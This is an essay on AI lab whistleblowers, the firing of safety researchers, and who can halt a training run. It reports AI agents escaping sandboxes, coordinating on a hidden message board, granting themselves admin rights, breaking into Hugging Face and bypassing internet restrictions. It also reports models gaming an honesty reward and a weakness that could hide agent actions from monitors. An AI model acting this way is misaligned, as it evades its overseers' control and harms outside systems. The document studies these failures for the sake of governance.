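OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute grew out of an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's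 technical contact.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It describes these events:

1. During the summer, Balesni and others worried about new model designs that would hide more of a model's chain of thought, the written working that lets people follow its reasoning. He helped write a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.
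2. Balesni says he also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.
3. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
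4. On 1 September, a news site called The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.
5. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.
6. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

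Each of the three says OpenAI gave a different reason:

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
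| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately |

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. They denied leaking to The Information and said their dealings with outsiders were within the scope of their jobs. They said they had coordinated those contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". In his own post, Balesni said he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

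OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces its statement, in which the research leaders said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They also said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

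### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. Korbak says the company told him its reason orally and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the leak, but Greenblatt denies passing it on. If the messages have disappeared, neither side may be able to prove what was in them.

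Both accounts could also be partly true. Greenblatt was an outside campaigner for more transparent models and, for a time, a METR contractor. Korbak considered the message part of his work with an auditor, but a security officer could have seen it as a private conversation with a suspected leaker. OpenAI had good reason to protect its model designs, which are very valuable to its competitors. It also had an obvious interest in limiting what METR could see, and Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access.

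Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees OpenAI as hypocritical for promising to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for allegedly doing so. The criticism is fair if the researchers shared only what their jobs allowed, but the promise does not let each employee decide what evaluators may see. The article is a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers and have no more access to the evidence than anyone else.

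In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

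This pattern is worrying, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Safety researchers who work with outsiders have more chances to break information rules than most of their colleagues, so a company that was merely strict about leaks would also dismiss more of them. An employer looking for an excuse to dismiss them would also find one more easily.

Staff who can't see the evidence will probably become more cautious even if OpenAI's dismissals were justified. If the dismissals make the engineer think her own risk is 10% instead of 5%, her expected loss doubles to $200,000 and her private threshold rises to 95%. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. That is plausible, but he has an interest in people believing it, and nobody seems to have surveyed the people who stayed.

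The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni repeated this worry. So far this has not happened. OpenAI has since announced that it ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from the inside, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. METR has also hired Greenblatt.

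In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. If employees noticed those signs, the case could reveal whom they told and how OpenAI responded. The suit rests on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it will not decide whether the dismissals were fair. None of the three researchers seems to have sued over them.

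### Quitting with a warning

Jacob Coxon avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning. He left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. In a post that received more than 115 million views, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Giving up the shares probably made Coxon more believable. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answers the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising. He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but they seem unlikely to have motivated him, since he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

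Unlike the engineer, Coxon did not identify a fault that the company could repair. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. His warning gave the public a reason to worry about the whole industry. Employees who resign also lose the access they would need to notice later faults.

People who stayed in their jobs also spoke out. In the same week, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, Julie Steele of OpenAI said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone. AI employees can evidently express alarming opinions in public, at least when many others are doing it, but none of these statements required them to reveal anything secret.

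Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week. According to The Irish Times, its aims include helping workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments, and she urged those who stay to think about how to use their leverage. Acting together makes sense because a company can easily dismiss one engineer but would struggle to replace 100. If 100 people sign a complaint and the company will punish only one at random, a $2 million loss becomes an expected loss of $20,000 each. A group helps less with the Friday night hazard, because only one person has seen the traffic. Sharing confidential details among colleagues at several companies could also get all of them dismissed.

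### The law in December 2026

No U.S. federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who report AI hazards. The main federal whistleblower laws for the private sector cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only people who report breaches of the law. California and the European Union have rules that apply to AI companies, and Congress is considering others.

| | Whom it covers | What they may report | Status |
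|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
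| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI-related law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Pending |

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a covered employee or using a contract to silence her. She is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports and tells a manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. If she can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because, as Sayidali and colleagues observe, almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation.

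Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it need only believe in good faith that there is a danger. The company must update her every month on its investigation and pass reports to its directors at least every quarter.

If Korbak told his managers about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 could protect him. But the law does not clearly cover what he told METR's staff, because METR is a private organisation and not on the law's list of recipients. SB 53 may also leave out a technician or recruiter who discovers a hazard by accident, because managing such risks is not her job.

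European protection is broader in most respects. A person who reports a breach needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower may go directly to the authorities and, in some circumstances, such as imminent danger, to the public. The European Commission also runs an anonymous online tool for reports about the AI Act. However, these rules may be of little help to a researcher in San Francisco whose American employer has dismissed her.

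The directive covers breaches of the law, not dangers in general. But the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a serious hazard may be breaking the law.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover internal and external reports and prevent companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. A dismissed worker could seek reinstatement and double back pay, although a payment based on salary might replace little of what she lost in shares. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues praise that version for covering contractors, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) interprets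 the original bill as covering them too.

In late September, Grassley asked for every senator's consent to pass his bill quickly, but it was still pending in November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill has supporters in both parties, so its prospects may depend more on whether Congress finds time for it than on which party is in control.

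Congress could also weaken California's law, SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from setting their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements for AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That list does not mention whistleblowers, but SB 53 protects people who report breaches of its transparency rules, and this protection would do little if the rules no longer applied. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary in November under which more protective state laws would survive. A Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate this year after the White House opposed it.

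### Catastrophic, or substantial and specific?

SB 53 and the federal bill differ most in how serious a danger must be for a report about it to be protected. Under SB 53, as Sayidali and colleagues summarise it, there must be a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill requires a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Courts have interpreted that phrase for decades in cases about government employees and have not required a catastrophe.

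The higher bar will keep out many minor complaints, but it is a poor filter for weak ones. Whether a report is weak depends on the evidence behind it, and SB 53's figures measure only how much harm might follow. These invented reports show the difference, though a court could decide any of them otherwise:

| What the employee reports | SB 53 | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that show a leak likely to cost outsiders $500 million | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
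| Logs that show a leak likely to cost outsiders $2 billion | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| A general fear that AI will kill everyone | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| A skipped test that the company's published safety plan requires | Probably protected | Protected only if the omission leaves a serious danger or breaks federal law |

The first row is the engineer's case, so her hazard might not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic even if she had perfect evidence. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have met it either. An employee who sees the first signs of a leak rarely knows whether it will cost $500 million or $2 billion, and a cautious one will assume the law does not cover her.

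Excluding reports of moderate hazards saves very little if the only cost is the time staff spend reading them. Suppose investigating a report that proves wrong takes $5,000 of staff time. Reporting a $500 million hazard is then worthwhile if the report has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, while halting work would require a chance of about 1%.

Legal protection is also worth something to people who have seen no hazard, so AI companies can expect some false reports like those in Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's experiment. Requiring reasonable belief and specific facts deals with this problem more directly than requiring a danger of 50 casualties, because someone who invents a danger can make it as large as they like.

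SB 53 requires the same catastrophic level of danger to protect a report to a manager as it does to protect a report to an outsider. This high threshold is easier to defend for outside reports, because it limits how many trade secrets leave the company and keeps trivial tips from overwhelming a small government office. Neither reason applies when an engineer tells her own manager. It would make more sense to protect internal reports about any substantial danger and, if legislators want to keep the catastrophic threshold, apply it only to outside reports.

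### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Staff can go to a manager, the legal or personnel teams, or a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, and the company promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of more capable models, to give staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's code of conduct prohibits retaliation and offers a helpline that accepts anonymous reports, but the code covers all misconduct and was not written with AI hazards in mind.

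None of these documents seems to set a firm deadline for a reply, so the most useful deadlines an employee has are probably SB 53's monthly updates and the EU's three-month limit. The companies also don't appear to pay staff for reporting hazards, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid outsiders who found security flaws or ways around a model's safeguards. An employee risks losing her shares by reporting a finding that may earn an outsider thousands of dollars.

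Anonymity also protects employees less than it appears to. If only three people knew about the strange traffic on Friday night, the company can guess who reported it. If an employer asks staff to unlock their personal phones during a leak investigation, they will doubt any promise of secrecy, even if the hotline itself is safe.

The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that staff need to know in advance what they may tell an outside evaluator, and a hotline doesn't give them that. Anthropic announced in October that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Hindustan Times reports that Korbak wants companies to write clear rules of this kind. A list of exceptions may hide some hazards, such as a dangerous architecture, but an employee can check it before she sends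 a message.

No one seems to publish figures on how many concerns AI employees raise, how many prove justified, or what happens to the people who raise them. Some of this information may become public in 2027, when SB 53 requires California's attorney general to begin publishing an anonymised annual summary of the reports that office receives from covered employees. The summary will not cover reports made only to a manager or an internal hotline.

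## Who can halt a training run, and when have AI companies done so?

AI companies publish little about what happens to individual employees' concerns, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described their own pauses in some detail. Each stopped training or testing for safety reasons more than once in 2026. Some of these pauses came weeks after staff first saw signs of trouble, which raises the question of who could have stopped the work sooner.

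### Executives, committees and the people on call

The companies' safety frameworks mostly deal with planned decisions, such as whether to release a finished model, and they give those decisions to senior people:

- OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of internal experts advises the executives who decide.
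- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the final say on whether a model met the required standard to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left the approval of plans for dangerous capabilities to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

An on-call engineer is unlikely to sit on any of these bodies and can't wait for one to meet. OpenAI promised clearer rules in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its staff had probably been unsure about some of this. An employee who doesn't know whether she may stop a run can justify messaging her manager and leaving it running. SLAC's procedure removes that doubt by giving every worker written authority to stop work.

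According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also stressed in September that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. The reported statement doesn't specify which people.

### What a team saw in May

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of their tasks ran in sandboxes without internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent used that service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent tricked the service into contacting the open internet on its behalf.

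An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, including the forbidden internet access. The team had seen roughly what the engineer sees on Friday night. The activity continued, and by the end of June agents had given themselves administrator rights over the package service.

OpenAI had another chance in early July, when the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

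In May, the people who could have acted on a warning sign did not learn of it. In July, OpenAI stopped and repaired the system but restarted it without finding out why the service had crashed. A right to halt work would have helped in May only if the team had thought the traffic was dangerous, and it would have done little in July unless someone had also insisted on an explanation for the crash before the restart.

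OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response. The note about a missing file now looks more sinister than it was, but unexpected internet access is harder to excuse because the sandbox existed to prevent it. The company had also set a precedent shortly before the attack, when it suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its work on a public website. OpenAI restored limited access only after replaying some of the model's past misbehaviour with new safeguards in place.

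The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from this attack. A page also helps only if the people who receive it are prepared to stop the work.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule of August 2026, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity after a highest-priority alert unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

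Under OpenAI's rule, a training run stops unless those who want it to continue can show that it is safe. Normally, someone who wants to stop a run has to persuade others that it is dangerous, and the run continues while they argue.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of these alerts go off and five signal real hazards. Within half an hour, the teams can prove that 70 of the false alarms are harmless and that two of the real hazards are dangerous, but they can't settle the other 28. As before, a needless halt costs $5 million, and failing to halt for a real hazard costs $500 million.

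| When the teams pause | Needless halts | Missed halts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they can prove the danger | 0 | 3 | $1.5 billion |
| Unless they can prove the alert is false | 25 | 0 | $125 million |
| At every alert, without checking | 95 | 0 | $475 million |

The first two rules differ only in the 28 uncertain cases. Three of those are real. That is about 11%, far above the 1% halting threshold. The example assumes no serious damage occurs during the half-hour, which would be wrong for a fast-moving attack.

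Much also depends on how honestly people clear alerts, because a team with a deadline could satisfy the rule by accepting a weak explanation as conclusive. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flag faulty reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks and scoring systems that a model trains on. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

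OpenAI's announcement of the rule does not include a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't check it against the table. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Anthropic has published counts for a different kind of check, a retrospective search of about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed these and found the four serious incidents the company already knew about, but no others as severe. That is about 2.3 million flags per incident, which is tolerable when a machine does the second check but would be far too many for an alarm that woke people up.

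On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced the rule, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was highest-priority, the run continued about two hours longer than the rule allows.

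Automation may have made the decision to halt a run harder. If people expect a machine to stop a dangerous run and it doesn't, they may conclude that the run isn't dangerous. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually be fully autonomous, so its staff will need to know what to do when one fails.

### The pauses of 2026

These were the main pauses that the two companies disclosed:

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | What allowed a restart |
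|---|---|---|---|
| April, for about a month | Anthropic's changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | Faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could fix them | Repairs and a new certification for each faulty environment |
| From 20 July | OpenAI's research runs in which models could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face attack | A separate review of each workload |
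| Summer, for two weeks (announced 18 August) | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack, and signs that Astra could be critically dangerous at hacking | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| August, for up to several weeks | Anthropic's hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, and rules for outside testers |
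| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | The agent that reached a chatbot | Repairs after AI agents had attacked the defences |
| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic's pre-training of its next model | No incident, but a higher safety standard | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |

OpenAI and Anthropic usually attribute these decisions to the company as a whole, so it is hard to know who made them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the November delay in an essay under his own name. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework required suitable safeguards first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

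Employees can also prompt a halt without making the final decision. On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Each pause stopped only part of a company's work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quickly restored a limited way to run code and gave safety research priority in the move to the more secure systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning within weeks but kept some high-risk environments switched off until staff could review them or install better monitoring. Partial halts like these disrupt less work, so they are worth calling on weaker evidence, but they are riskier than a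 complete halt if nobody yet knows how far the problem extends.

The companies have published few costs in dollars. OpenAI says its security work came at great cost and delayed research. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects for the November delay, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported, though other news may have contributed.

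A company that notices a problem soon after it appears can halt the run and lose much less training. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. It discarded three days of training, changed the faulty environments and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits.

The companies also judge for themselves whether it is safe to restart. Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, its own AI agents had found ways to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and decided never to resume training the model that had contacted the chatbot. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses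 from a pilot review carried out earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

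Anthropic is also trying out an automatic pause. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The wait gives researchers time to examine the model before using it to develop the next one. Because the pause applies to every such model, no employee has to claim that a particular model is dangerous, and nobody is embarrassed if researchers find nothing.

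Two weeks may be too short. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to get from the first warning signs in late May to the alert of 19 July. Anthropic took even longer to discover one of its own incidents, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026. The company learned of it only after August, when it found a batch of records that an earlier search had missed. People deliberately looking for problems should find them faster, but some problems will probably still take more than 14 days to find. Amodei wants a longer wait for the whole industry, initially 60 to 90 days, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

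### Were any of the pauses needless?

The best candidate for a needless halt is Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Shortly before the planned release, members of the company's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release, even though competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites a Bloomberg report.

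On that evidence, the hazard was not real and the halt was unnecessary, but the team does not seem to have been too quick to stop. If the delay cost $20 million and a model that could help to make such weapons would cause $10 billion of damage, stopping was worthwhile as long as the chance that the model had this ability was above 0.2%. The warning also went to someone who could act on it, and the tests settled the question within days.

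The pauses of 2026 are harder to dismiss as unnecessary. The Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude were real. During its April freeze, Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using in training, and it reinstated those environments only after repairing them.

OpenAI's September pause is less clear-cut. The agent asked a chatbot about the capital of France and a few research clues, which did no obvious damage. But OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company could no longer rely on that argument once the assumption proved false.

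The flaws that OpenAI found during the pause do not prove that it needed to stop. A company that sets teams of AI agents to attack its own systems for a week or more will nearly always find some, and Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues. The pause was necessary only if OpenAI could not have found and repaired the flaws safely while training continued. Its agents found no internet route that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from the monitors, so the danger of continuing may have been modest, though OpenAI could not have known this on 20 September.

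Nobody can judge Anthropic's current delay in this way, because no specific hazard prompted it. If the next model behaves well, critics and supporters may disagree about whether the six weeks were wasted or contributed to the good behaviour.

In these cases, needless halts have done less damage than failures to halt. The companies have also been too ready to accept innocent explanations. In July, Anthropic described Claude's break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now says it should have relied less on the models' account.

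### When stopping alone seems pointless

Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

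The halting formula shows why a company might want this exception. Suppose a powerful new kind of model could cause $500 million of damage, and a needless halt would normally cost the company $5 million. If a rival is about to build the same kind of model, halting may only delay the damage. If there is an 80% chance that the rival causes it anyway, halting prevents an expected $100 million of damage instead of $500 million. Losing customers to the rival might also raise the cost of a needless halt to $50 million. The risk threshold for halting then rises from 1% to 50/150, or 33%, so even a company that cared about everyone's losses as well as its own could decide to continue at a 20% risk.

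This reasoning is valid only for dangers that rivals would create anyway. If a leaking sandbox lets OpenAI's agents break into another company's computers, stopping them prevents that damage whatever Anthropic or Google does. Managers under pressure could easily confuse the two cases and use competition as a reason to tolerate a fault that is entirely their own.

Competition can also make companies reluctant to admit that they have paused training. The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks after the July incidents, so that pause may well have been under way when it made the claim.

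If every company paused together, the threshold in the example would fall back towards 1%. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked for something like this in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two advocacy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with much of the work behind the letter.

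Signing the letter was much safer than refusing OpenAI's exit terms had been in 2024. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. The signatures are therefore evidence that many employees want the industry to be able to slow down, but not that they would feel safe stopping a run their own managers wanted to continue.

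Nine months after it dropped its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model, so a company can pause without having promised to. But a voluntary pause is easier to abandon, especially if a rival releases something impressive in the meantime. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January. He has also urged the industry to slow down, but his competitors have no obligation to do so.

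## How could an AI lab reward reports and halts without inviting needless ones?

A voluntary pause depends on executives, who often hear about a hazard later than the staff who found it. An AI lab could avoid that delay by letting those staff stop the work themselves, but they might then stop it too often. The most promising compromise is to keep the first stop short and inexpensive, protect anyone who calls it honestly, and require someone else's agreement to extend it. No AI company seems to have published a trial of such a scheme, so the case for it rests on invented numbers and inference from other industries.

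### Proposals so far

Commenters in online discussions about AI safety have wondered whether labs could adopt the stop-work authority that some other industries use. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out the idea in more detail for an imagined US government project that takes over the development of the most powerful AI. A pause would go roughly like this:

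1. A member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger tells a designated contact to pause the training run. She does not need to be senior.
2. The contact, one of several senior people who take turns, carries out the instruction. While on duty he stays away from the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
3. She justifies the pause in writing to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour.
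4. If they find the threat credible, they take it to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
5. The board decides whether to resume, after the technical teams have argued from evidence that resuming is safe.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that someone could use this power for sabotage, but expects the damage to be limited because senior approval is required after the first hour. In a weaker version, staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to consider the request quickly. That would prevent more needless halts, but it might be too slow if a model could escape control within hours. The proposal draws on interviews with experts, and nobody has tried it.

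*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes halts triggered by failed tests rather than by employees' concerns. If tests show that a model has sufficiently dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and other developers do the same. They investigate, add safeguards and resume only once they meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett think the most promising version for now is a single auditor who tests every company's models and decides when work may resume, though they eventually want a law. They say there is no empirical evidence yet for the benefits, and they leave open how dangerous a model's abilities must be to trigger a pause.

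A more recent proposal, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), would place an outside supervisor in each lab who could block a defined list of actions, such as starting a very large training run. A fund shared by the labs would pay the supervisor, and no lab could dismiss her. Three of the authors acknowledge that they have an interest in the idea, since they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

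The law currently adds little. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully set out when it could start again.

### Who stops, who extends and who restarts

Letting more people stop a run increases needless halts and reduces missed ones, though perhaps by less than expected. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use. He died ten days later. An AI lab could limit the authority to people who work on the run, its tests or its security, since they are most likely to recognise a hazard, and let everyone else ask one of them to act. The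 lab would also need to rehearse halts with the people who hold that authority.

The length of the first stop matters more than the number of people who can call it. A mistaken stop does less harm if it is short, so people can act on weaker evidence. The closest precedent is the cord Toyota workers pull to stop the assembly line, but a problem on a car line usually takes a minute to understand, whereas strange behaviour in a model may take weeks. If the run restarts automatically after a short hold, unsafe work could resume before anyone understands the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a brief emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.

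Requiring a second person to agree to a halt prevents some needless halts but also some necessary ones, as in the earlier example of two people judging the same run. The requirement does less harm if the run is paused while that person decides, because no damage builds up in the meantime. The second person should not be the manager responsible for meeting the deadline. A lab must also decide what happens if the second person is still unsure when the time limit expires. Keeping the run paused, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does, suits hazards that could cause severe harm. For milder hazards, the lab could reasonably restart the run and keep investigating.

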